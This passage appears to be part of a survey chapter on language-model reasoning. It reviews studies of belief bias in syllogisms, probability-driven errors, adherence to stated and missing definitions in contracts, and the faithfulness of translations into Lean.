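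A content effect occurs when the believability of a conclusion influences judgments of validity. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured it in ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises like those above, and kept 30% for the test. If V and I are the percentages of valid and invalid arguments that a model judges correctly, the content effect is

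½ [(V believable − V unbelievable) + (I unbelievable − I believable)]

It is 0 if belief makes no difference and 100 if belief settles every answer. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, the effect was

½ [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8

The same formula works for people. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. The table shows these results as percentages of correct answers.

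| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1983 | 89 | 56 | 90 | 29 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct answer | 100 | 29 | 93 | 81 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, step by step | 96 | 71 | 98 | 93 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 100 | 61 | 98 | 68 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 99 | 93 | 100 | 87 | 9.5 |
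| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 97 | 61 | 97 | 91 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, step by step | 99 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 1.7 |

Across the ten models, the effect ranged from about 6 to 42 points for direct answers and from −1 to 15 when the models reasoned step by step, all below the figure for people. The comparison is rough because the people and the models judged different syllogisms. The earlier *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) gave people and models the same kinds of task and found similar patterns in both. The newest models are larger than these ten and usually reason before answering, so their content effects may well be smaller.

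Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't include arguments with invented words in this test, so we can't tell how much believable conclusions helped the models and how much unbelievable ones hurt them. In earlier work, Bertolazzi and others trained models on arguments with invented words to counter the effect of prior beliefs, which were no help with such arguments.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found one direction in the models' hidden states that separates arguments judged valid from those judged invalid, and another that separates statements judged true from those judged false. The two directions are fairly similar, and shifting a hidden state along the second often changed whether the model judged an argument valid. The researchers suspect the similarity comes from the training text, in which valid arguments usually have true premises. When they adjusted Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states to separate the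 two directions, the content effect fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they were more evenly spread.

Written reasoning doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that worked through an invalid syllogism and called it "a classic example of a valid deductive argument". The surest way to remove the effect is to have a program judge the argument's form. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on one part of a syllogism competition this way.

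Content also affects how models reason about conditionals. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule of the form "if p then q". They tend to do better when the rule concerns what someone is allowed to do, and they often mistakenly pick the cards that the rule mentions. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found both tendencies in models.

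### Improbable answers

McCoy and colleagues proposed a more general explanation in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Models learn by predicting likely text, so when they are unsure of an answer, they should lean towards the more probable string of words, even in a task where probability is irrelevant. We can picture this as scoring each possible answer by

P(input | answer) × P(answer)

though the paper doesn't claim that models literally compute these numbers. Suppose the input favours the right answer by 3 to 1, but a wrong answer is ten times as common in ordinary text. The wrong answer then wins by 10 to 3. If careful working raises the evidence for the right answer to 1,000 to 1, the right answer wins by 100 to 1. This would explain why step-by-step reasoning reduces content effects, since it leaves less uncertainty for prior beliefs to settle.

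One of the paper's tests was a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". Decoding takes the same steps for any message, but models did better when the message was probable English. They also did better on common versions of a task, such as a shift of 13, than on rare ones, such as a shift of 12.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It still decoded 92% of the most probable messages but only 47% of the least probable. But the difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. The model scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, although the second task took far more reasoning. A difference reappeared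 when the researchers made the sorting and cipher tasks harder.

That model is more than two years old, so its 47% is a poor guide to current models. Some slightly later reasoning models still had trouble with uncommon shifts. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), better instructions helped most with those shifts and also improved results for weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini. McCoy and colleagues suggested letting models run code, which would decode a strange message as accurately as an ordinary one. Many models can now do this, but it works only when someone can write a program for the task.

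### Missing rules, unreliable rules or faulty questions?

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix, like the "un-" in "unlikely", or as the word "not". This difference would not be expected from a model that had no rule for negation, which should fail on both forms, or from one that applied a rule reliably, which should succeed on both.

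*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason for these errors. Open models that answered questions about negation wrongly still had components that processed it correctly, but attention in the late layers promoted simple shortcuts instead. Disabling that attention greatly improved accuracy. Qwen3-14B's results on syllogisms also fit this account. Its accuracy on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions rose from 61% to 98% when it reasoned before answering, without any further training. In most of these errors, then, the models seem to have the rules in some form but apply them unreliably.

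The strongest evidence that models lack a rule for "not" is Yoon and colleagues' finding that the word pushes a model away from one answer and towards a favoured one. But they studied models answering directly from the prompt. A model that first writes that Madrid is the capital of Spain can use that sentence to rule Madrid out, so it may be able to apply the rule over several steps even if it can't in one.

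Faulty questions account for some of the rest, though nobody has measured how much. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found three recurring sources of wrong labels in general benchmarks. Rules for building questions automatically sometimes mark the worse answer as correct, new benchmarks copy errors from old ones, and some questions have no single best answer. Entailment tests are prone to the last problem because people read the same sentence differently.

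*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses a collection of 500 entailment items that helps to separate mistakes from real disagreement. Four annotators labelled each item and explained their choices. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations again without knowing whose they were. If an annotator rejects their own earlier label, it was probably a mistake. If two different labels are still accepted, the item has two defensible answers, and a model that gives the less popular one hasn't necessarily misread the sentence.

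## Can a model keep to an exact definition?

Two readers can disagree about what an ordinary sentence entails without either being wrong, but a definition should settle the matter, as the definition of "business day" in the earlier lease did for Saturdays. A model that works with defined terms must be able to apply definitions it already knows, follow new ones that clash with ordinary usage, and recognize when a passage depends on a definition it hasn't seen. The evidence on current models is most worrying for the third ability.

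### Stating a definition and applying it

We usually assume that someone who can define a haiku can also recognize one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for models. They had seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then asked each model to apply the concepts it had defined correctly by deciding whether examples fitted the concept, writing examples under set conditions, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit.

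The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misjudged whether examples fitted the definition about 27.5% of the time. The paper reports this rate as 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1.

The researchers call such a failure a "potemkin", after the fake villages that hid the lack of real ones. Their theory treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S such that, for any interpretation f that a person might have,

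if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

On this view, keystones exist because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. A few well-chosen exam questions can therefore rule out every human misunderstanding. But a model might interpret the concept in a way no person would, pass the same exam, and still misapply it.

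That much follows from the definitions. The trouble is that the researchers assumed, without measuring it, that people who can define these concepts can also apply them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't use. The syllogism experiment from 1983 suggests the same, since many of the people who accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions could presumably have said what makes an argument valid. The post's writer still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, which seems reasonable for the simpler concepts. (The writer also halves all three rates to undo the scaling, although only the first needs it.)

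Some of the failures are also less strange than Mancoridis and colleagues suggest. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't. The researchers say no person would give this combination of answers, but someone who couldn't think of a rhyme might well do it, since finding a word that both rhymes and makes sense takes more than knowing what a rhyme is.

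To address the objection that one definition is too little to go on, the researchers simulated a harder exam, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly before they credited it with the concept. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right. But ten in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

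Another of their experiments measured how often models contradict themselves, which requires no comparison with people. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether its own text was an example. The contradiction rate was about 11% overall, 32% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini. However, reasoning models were not consistently better at applying the concepts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a reasoning trace.

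Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, again tested for self-contradiction, using ten mostly newer models and 491 concepts. They didn't repeat the comparison between defining and applying. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged examples they had written to be valid and 0.67 when they judged those they had written to be invalid. The previous year's average converts to 0.78 on this scale, halfway between the two. The concepts were different, so the comparison is loose, but it shows no sign of progress. GPT-5 scored above 0.9 on both tasks, while the later GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69, though the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

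A model can also be consistent but wrong. In Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests on medical cases, the most self-consistent models also tended to repeat more of the mistakes that physicians had identified. We therefore can't tell from their results whether newer models apply definitions more accurately than the models of 2025 did.

### Judging definitions from a standard

An international standard defines thousands of software engineering terms, including "fault", "failure" and "error", which engineers distinguish from one another. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from the standard and made an altered version of each, removing a phrase from 2,678 and replacing words in the other 1,940. They then asked five models whether each definition was correct, testing one model both with and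 without reasoning. The last column of the table averages the other two, so a model that rejected every definition would score 0, 100 and 50.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Altered definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33% | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 33% | 90% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 92% | 57% |
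| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16% | 96% | 56% |

Ejaz and colleagues had expected the opposite, with nearly perfect scores on the correct definitions and poor scores on the altered ones. They conclude that the models don't understand the terminology at an expert level. They also write that all the models were much better at catching altered definitions than at accepting correct ones, but Opus 4.6 was better at accepting correct ones. The averages suggest that Opus differs from the other models mainly in how readily it accepts a definition, and only a little in how well it distinguishes correct definitions from altered ones.

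The prompt makes it hard to draw conclusions about terminology. It consists of the question "Is this technical definition correct?" followed by the definition, but as printed it has no place for the term. One definition, for example, describes a variable that sets the structure "of a neural network" and the way the network is trained, but the prompt would not tell the model that the term is "hyperparameter". The model has to guess the term before it can judge the definition, and a correct definition of "hyperparameter" would be incorrect for another term. When the researchers sorted the models' explanations, they listed reasoning about the wrong concept entirely as one kind of bad reasoning, which would be an odd mistake if the prompt had named the concept.

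The altered definitions have problems too. Removing "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter leaves "variable used to define the structure and how it is trained", where "it" no longer refers to anything. A careful reader could reject this without knowing what a hyperparameter is. Replacing words turned the definition of an ontology into "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects", which barely makes sense. The models may have caught many of the altered definitions by their awkward English.

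Other alterations are so mild that accepting them is reasonable. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the altered version leaves out those last words. GPT-5.2 accepted it and explained that the spare takes over when the primary element fails, filling the gap as most human readers would. The researchers write of such definitions that "nothing in the text is technically wrong". The shorter version passes if the test is whether a reader would understand the term, as it is for a dictionary, but fails if the wording must cover exactly the right cases. The prompt doesn't specify which test to use. Of the 69 altered definitions that every model accepted, 62 had only lost a phrase.

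The study does establish that most of these models readily find fault when asked whether a text is correct. For each configuration, the researchers read a sample of 50 definitions that the model had wrongly rejected. In all but one configuration, they judged at least 86% of the model's reasons to be faulty, often because it had invented a requirement. The exception was GPT-5.2 with reasoning, which mostly gave coherent reasons but held the definitions to a stricter standard than the official one. Ejaz and colleagues accept that a general bias towards rejection could explain all their results. This possible bias matters to anyone who uses a model to check a glossary. Naming the term, showing both versions and asking which is right would be a better test of what the models know.

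The researchers advise users to put the definitions of important terms in the prompt instead of relying on the model to know them. This works only if the model follows those definitions.

### Following a new definition

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested models on 1,244 human-written items from *Inverse Scaling*, a 2023 project by McKenzie and colleagues. Each item gives a word a new meaning and then asks a question that depends on it. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of the items and GPT-5.6-terra in 95.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the new definitions, both models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the definitions made the difference. The best models can evidently set ordinary usage aside when the prompt tells them to. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, followed the new meaning in only 63.0% of the items, so users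 can't assume that every recent model will do this reliably.

A contract defines a term once and then continues for many pages, often using related words in their ordinary senses. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, studied how a later sentence can affect a model's use of a definition. They combined 30 common English words into 870 ordered pairs and told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word of each pair as if it were the other. For example, the model might be told to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then have to continue the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". Without the instruction, the natural word ("mouse" here) had an average probability of 18% and the other word ("letter") had 0%. With the instruction, the natural word fell to 2% and the other word rose to 59%.

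The researchers then added a sentence between the instruction and the sentence to be continued, without saying that it was related to the instruction. The table uses short examples in the style of the paper's.

| Sentence after the instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" | What its usage suggests | Effect on the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs." | "Letter" means mouse | Almost none |
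| "She put a stamp on the letter." | "Letter" keeps its ordinary meaning | Weakened it |
| "The mouse eats crumbs." | The usual word for a mouse is still "mouse" | Reversed it |
| "She put a stamp on the mouse." | "Mouse" means letter | Reversed it |

A reversal means that the model's preference switched from one word of the pair to the other. The extra sentences had very little effect without the instruction, so the reversals came from combining the sentences with the instruction. Four other wordings of the instruction gave similar results on a smaller set of 56 pairs.

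Goworek and Dubossarsky take this to mean that the model treats a definition as evidence that later text can outweigh, rather than as a fixed rule. Their measure only partly supports this. The instruction covers how to interpret the word "letter", while the test measures which word the model writes. Someone who followed the instruction exactly would read "letter" as "mouse" but could still call a mouse a mouse. On that strict view, the model had already gone beyond the instruction when it wrote that the cat chased a letter. "The mouse eats crumbs" doesn't conflict with the instruction and only returned the model to the ordinary word. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch between interpreting and writing, and they say they can't tell from the results whether the word's meaning changed for the model or only the model's tendency to write it.

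The study also covers only one model, which dates from 2024 and had to give its next word without reasoning first. The 870 pairs reuse the same 30 words, so they provide less evidence than 870 independent pairs would. The results show that such reversals can happen, so a user shouldn't assume a model is still following a definition just because it is still in the prompt. They don't show how often reversals happen in other models. GPT-6-astra's 99.8% shows that a language model can follow a stated definition almost always, but the *Inverse Scaling* items weren't designed to put contrary usage between the definition and the question. Running the 870 pairs on a current model, with questions about what the redefined word means, would show whether the weakness remains.

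### When the definition is missing

A distribution agreement in CUAD, a collection of 510 commercial contracts, uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report any unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6-terra whether the distributor has to report a rival's use of a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. The model answered incorrectly when they gave it only the reporting clause, but correctly when they added the definition.

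The first answer is sensible for someone who has seen only that clause. As Wu and Xiao explain, writers leave out what they expect their readers to know, and the clause's author was writing for people who had read the definitions. A model often hasn't read them, because many systems search a long document and give the model only a few passages. In the researchers' searches of the contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29–44% of the time.

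The study used four-option multiple-choice questions. The most controlled set used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms were a mix of common words with new meanings, made-up words, and words in their usual sense. The table shows how often two models answered incorrectly without the definitions.

| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
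| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word in its usual sense | 14.8% | 4.2% |

GPT-6-astra followed nearly every redefinition in the *Inverse Scaling* items, so it can set a usual meaning aside, but here it had no way of knowing that it should. The made-up words were the least familiar but caused fewer errors than the redefined ones, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the errors. A made-up word has no usual meaning, so the model has to work out its meaning from the passage. The passages and answer options must have helped a good deal, because guessing would have produced errors 75% of the time. With a redefined word, the usual meaning supplies an answer straight away, and the passage may contain no evidence against it.

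### Mistakes that don't look like guesses

A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so people who check an answer by asking again, as many do, can miss errors if they expect a model that doesn't know to vary its answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of 761 questions from the invented vocabularies incorrectly, and Wu and Xiao looked at ten further answers to each of the 229. For 93 of them (41%), all ten answers gave the same wrong option. Taking a majority vote would have left 142 of the errors (62%) in place. That share was 65% for redefined words and 43% for words in their usual sense.

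The original answers came from a setting that makes a model choose its most probable continuation, while the ten later answers to each question included some randomness. Yet for 61 of the 229 questions, all ten later answers were right. This would hardly ever happen if randomness were the only difference, so something else may have changed between the two runs. The exact share of errors that repeat is therefore uncertain, though many clearly do.

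Asking a second model doesn't help much either. Of the shared questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, DeepSeek V4 Flash also got 78% wrong, when 29% would be expected if the two models' errors were unrelated.

The researchers also tested whether a model's uncertainty could help identify its wrong answers. They compared wrong answers with right ones and calculated how often the wrong one had more disagreement among the ten samples, or lower stated confidence. Chance would give 50%. Across all kinds of words, both measures scored 62%. For redefined words, disagreement scored 56% and stated confidence 46%, neither clearly different from chance. Stated confidence was more useful for made-up words, at 72%, possibly because models are less certain about unfamiliar words.

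They tried the same thing with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score for its own answers. Jev's confidence was a much better guide to its errors when the prompt explained the term. Depending on the set of questions, it picked out errors 64–66% of the time without definitions and 79–87% of the time with an explanation. But Jev also made different and fewer mistakes with the explanation, so its judgment of its own answers may not have improved.

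These experiments test recognition only indirectly. Nobody asked the models whether the passage used a term that it didn't define, and the models couldn't decline to answer or search the rest of the document. They might do better if asked directly or given those options. In the research on clarification, most models recognized far more of the ambiguous questions when asked about ambiguity than they pointed out unprompted. Wu and Xiao say that the reporting clause gives no sign of the narrow meaning of "Trademarks". The clause doesn't show what the word means, but anyone who knows contracts would infer from the capital letter that a definition probably exists, and a lawyer who saw only that clause would ask for the definitions page.

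### Whose definition?

A user who doesn't have the definition might ask the model to explain the term before answering. Wu and Xiao compared this with supplying the definition. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the 761 questions four times, with different notes in the prompt.

| Note in the prompt | Correct, all 761 questions | Correct, 180 questions with no giveaway words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 61.7% |
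| The original definition | 96.6% | 91.1% |
| An explanation that a model drafted from the original | 94.9% | 88.3% |
| The model's own explanation, written without the original | 70.8% | 54.4% |

Some of the right answers shared words with the notes, so a model could have matched words without applying the definition. On a subset of 456 questions, a simple rule that picked the option sharing the most words with the drafted explanation was right 68.6% of the time. The last column covers the 180 questions where this rule doesn't single out an option for any of the three notes. The original definition still helped greatly on these questions, though they may contain other clues.

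The model's own explanation corrected 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones, a net gain of only seven right answers. It helped so little because general knowledge about trademarks can't reveal which names a particular company listed in a particular exhibit. A more capable model would lack the same information, although it might be better at detecting that it needed to check the exhibit.

Paraphrasing a definition can also make it less useful to a model. On questions about the slang of 35 Reddit communities, the communities' own glossary entries raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's accuracy from 65.7% to 93.2%, while explanations that a model had drafted from those entries raised it only to 79.0%. The model that wrote the questions had seen the glossary entries, which makes this test less reliable.

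### Why contracts were harder

The definitions seemed to help much less in real contracts. Without them, GPT-5.6-terra got 320 of 1,500 questions about CUAD contracts wrong. Adding the contract's own definition fixed 163 of these errors but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 84.0%.

The sample deliberately included many difficult questions. Wu and Xiao used a small model with access to the official answers to sort 6,529 questions into five groups by likely difficulty, then drew 300 from each. GPT-5.6-terra got 1.0% wrong in the easiest group and 52.3% in the hardest. Adjusted for group size, its error rate without definitions is 13.2%.

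The definitions didn't help more partly because a contract's definition often refers to other text. If "Trademarks" means the names in Exhibit A, the definition is of little use without the exhibit. In one question that the researchers reviewed, the answer depended on a redacted exhibit. The extracted definition can also be incomplete, or the model can misapply it. Some of the questions were also flawed.

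Wu and Xiao had a model sort the 157 remaining errors by cause. It attributed 53 to the usual meaning overriding the definition, 39 to defective questions, 35 to missing links to other parts of the contract, and 15 to incomplete definitions. It assigned one error to another cause and left 14 unlabeled. Wu and Xiao call this analysis inconclusive, and nobody has checked the labels. But if the labels are roughly right, only about a third of the remaining errors are cases where the model had the definition but followed ordinary usage.

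A second set of contract questions supports this. The researchers tied these 671 questions more closely to the definitions. With the contract's original wording, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2%. So definitions in contracts aren't generally too complicated for current models to apply. How much a definition helps depends largely on whether the question can be answered from it.

### How good are the answer keys?

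A model drafted the questions and the official answers, which matters more than usual here because mistakes in the answer key would look exactly like the repeated, confident errors that the researchers report. If an official answer is wrong, good models will all confidently give the same correct answer every time and be marked wrong.

To test the answer keys, the researchers had two models check 20 questions from each set against the source. Both models supported the official answer for 18 of the questions about invented vocabularies, 13 about contracts, 5 about the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange, and 3 about Reddit slang. These figures aren't error rates, because for most of the other questions at least one model classified the answer as impossible to settle from the source. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 of the 80 questions, mainly those where the checks had disagreed,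 and found 10 official answers supported and 14 questions invalid or impossible to settle from the source. One of these 14 had only the letters A to D as its options. Another treated a removal as compulsory when the contract only allowed it.

The main findings for the invented vocabularies hold despite these doubts. The model that wrote those questions had examples of how people used each term but not the definition. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers matched the official ones 96.6% of the time once it had the definition, which would be very unlikely if many of the official answers were wrong. The difference in results between the original definition and the model's own explanation is also far too large for a few bad questions to explain.

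The contract figures are much less certain. Faulty answer keys could explain many of the 157 remaining errors and some of the 83 answers that the definitions "spoiled", since a model that reads a definition correctly will disagree with a wrong key. Wu and Xiao note that their rankings of difficult questions hardly change when they remove the 14 bad ones. That is reassuring about those 14, but this check doesn't cover the thousands of questions that nobody has reviewed. The questions about Reddit and the cryptocurrency exchange are weaker still, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.

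The error rates also don't show how often missing definitions cause trouble in ordinary work, because the researchers wrote the questions to target cases where a term's local meaning might differ from its usual one. On two existing tests with contracts, adding definitions made almost no difference. Scores for finding the clauses on a given subject changed by at most 0.3 points out of 100, and accuracy at judging whether a contract supports a given statement rose by at most 1.1 points. A user needs to know how the contract defines "Term" to work out when the insurance can lapse, but not to find the insurance clause.

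For questions of that second kind, a system can supply the missing information without relying on the model to detect the gap. In a test with 1,200 contract questions, 82.1% of answers were correct when a search returned only the most relevant passages. When the system also looked up every defined term it detected and added the definitions to the prompt, 88.2% were correct.

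## Does translation into a formal language supply the missing precision?

A model can misapply a definition even when the correct one is in its prompt, as some did with contracts. One remedy is to have the model only translate the text into a formal language, then have an ordinary program that follows exact rules work out the answer.

Take the earlier sentence "No more than two of the five reviewers failed to reject the paper", and let r be the number of reviewers who rejected it. A user wants to know whether a majority did. The model should write

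5 − r ≤ 2

and pass this to a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas. The solver derives r ≥ 3 and answers yes. If the model overlooks "failed to", it writes

r ≤ 2

and the solver answers no. The solver reasons correctly both times. It receives only the formula, so it has no way to notice that the formula and the sentence differ.

### What each step guarantees

Developers can make sure that the model's output is a valid formula by using a grammar constraint, which sets the probability of any next token that would break the formal language's rules to zero. After "5 − r ≤", for example, the model can write a number or a variable but not another "≤". Unless the output hits a length limit, it is always well formed. But the constraint doesn't prevent the wrong translation, because "r ≤ 2" is as well formed as "5 − r ≤ 2".

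If a solver has no bugs, its conclusion follows from the formulas. Similarly, a database correctly computes the result of whichever query the model wrote, whether that result is an average rental price of $2.00 or $1.50.

For problems too hard for any solver alone, a model can write a proof and a proof checker can test every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers this one of the best uses of language models because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense: the checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. The checker is also a small program, so people need to trust only a little code.

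This is right about proofs, but no comparable check exists for translations. To reject a bad translation, a program would need an exact account of what the English sentence means, and if we had that account, we wouldn't need the model to translate the sentence.

### From early systems to Fermat

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, trace this division of labour to 2022, when Wu and others used language models to translate mathematics into formal statements. In 2023, Draft, Sketch, and Prove had a model write a proof in ordinary language and then turn it into a formal one. In 2024, another group used formal translations to check models' answers to quantitative problems. The perfect competition score on syllogisms mentioned earlier also came from using a program to check an argument's form.

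Most recent work uses Lean, a language in which people and models write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs for a program to check. Its users share a large library called Mathlib. Projects have grown very large, and Anthropic's recent Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 13 million lines, according to *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). Nobody will compare that much Lean with the original proof by hand, so it matters how often translations go wrong and whether anything can catch the errors.

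### One theorem, three translations

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give a small example. A standard theorem holds that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. Let K be a set of real numbers and f a function that is continuous on K. Here are three Lean translations, put back into words:

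- **A.** If K is compact and nonempty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- **B.** If K is compact, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- **C.** If K is compact and nonempty, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

All three compile, so they are well formed in Lean. A is the theorem. B is false because the empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it (there are no points where continuity could fail), but it contains no x. C is trivially true, since for any y we can choose x = y, and f(y) ≤ f(y). Its "for every" and "there is" are in the wrong order, so it doesn't state that f has a maximum.

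A prover, a program that searches for proofs, may reveal that B is a bad translation by proving it false. It won't reveal the fault in C, which is so easy to prove that anyone who took a successful proof as a sign of a good translation would prefer it to A.

Mohammad and Sheikh count only A as faithful, but B is the more literal translation because the English sentence doesn't contain the word "nonempty". Mathematicians supply the missing condition because they assume that the author meant something true, much as listeners in Grice's account assume that a speaker is cooperating. A literal translation would turn a famous theorem into a false statement. Writing the theorem in Lean usefully makes the condition explicit, but someone first has to infer that it belongs there.

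Sometimes the missing information is on another page. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, describe an exercise from an algebra textbook about a vector space V. Earlier in the book, the author explains that the scalars, the numbers that multiply vectors, may be either the real or the complex numbers. The experts who built a widely used collection of Lean translations accepted a version of the exercise that covered only the complex numbers, and a later group of experts corrected it.

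### How often does the meaning change?

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way. They don't name the system or explain how the labellers judged the translations, so the figure is only a rough indication.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) studied 227 statements from four university textbooks, translated into Lean with no official Lean versions to compare against. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. To test this rule, they had three people grade another system's translations of 59 of the statements. The rule agreed with the majority in 54 cases. In a larger sample, people accepted about a fifth of the compiling translations that the rule had rejected, so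 it was too strict more often than too lenient.

The table shows results for several systems. For the last two, only GPT-5.2 judged faithfulness.

| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
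| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

When GPT-5.2 could read Lean's error messages and revise its work, 149 more translations compiled, but only 82 more also passed the faithfulness test. The number that compiled without passing rose from 9 to 76. A model that revises until the errors disappear can produce a translation that compiles but doesn't mean the same thing as the original.

One of these failures looks like a perfect translation, but the translator used "inverse" as the textbook does, and Mathlib defines it differently. The textbook statement is that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version has the same conditions and conclusion, but for convenience Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets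 every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

GPT-5.2 with all the tools produced 67 translations that compiled but failed the test. People reviewed all of them, and a majority of reviewers confirmed 54 as real errors, nearly a quarter of all 227 statements.

The newest models seem to be far better than this. Of the translations that compiled, GPT-5.2 rejected 25 by GPT-6 Astra and 29 by Opus 5.5. Zhang and colleagues had Opus 5.5 examine each rejection with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol check its findings. The two models classified only one of the rejected Astra translations and three of the Opus ones as translation errors, and attributed the other rejections to GPT-5.2's misjudgment or to faults in the textbook statements.

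One reason for caution is that Opus reviewed some of its own work, and in a trial on translations that people had labelled, its review missed about one error in six. Both models may also have been trained on these textbooks, which are freely available online, and nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between the newest models and GPT-5.2. On single textbook statements, the best models probably now do better than the 19% and 57.7% figures suggest.

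### Can models judge translations?

As translators improve, a larger share of a judge's rejections are wrong, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad translations and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations that compile are bad, it rejects 270 of them and 70 of the 700 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 of them and 99 of the 990 good ones, so only 8% of its rejections are correct.

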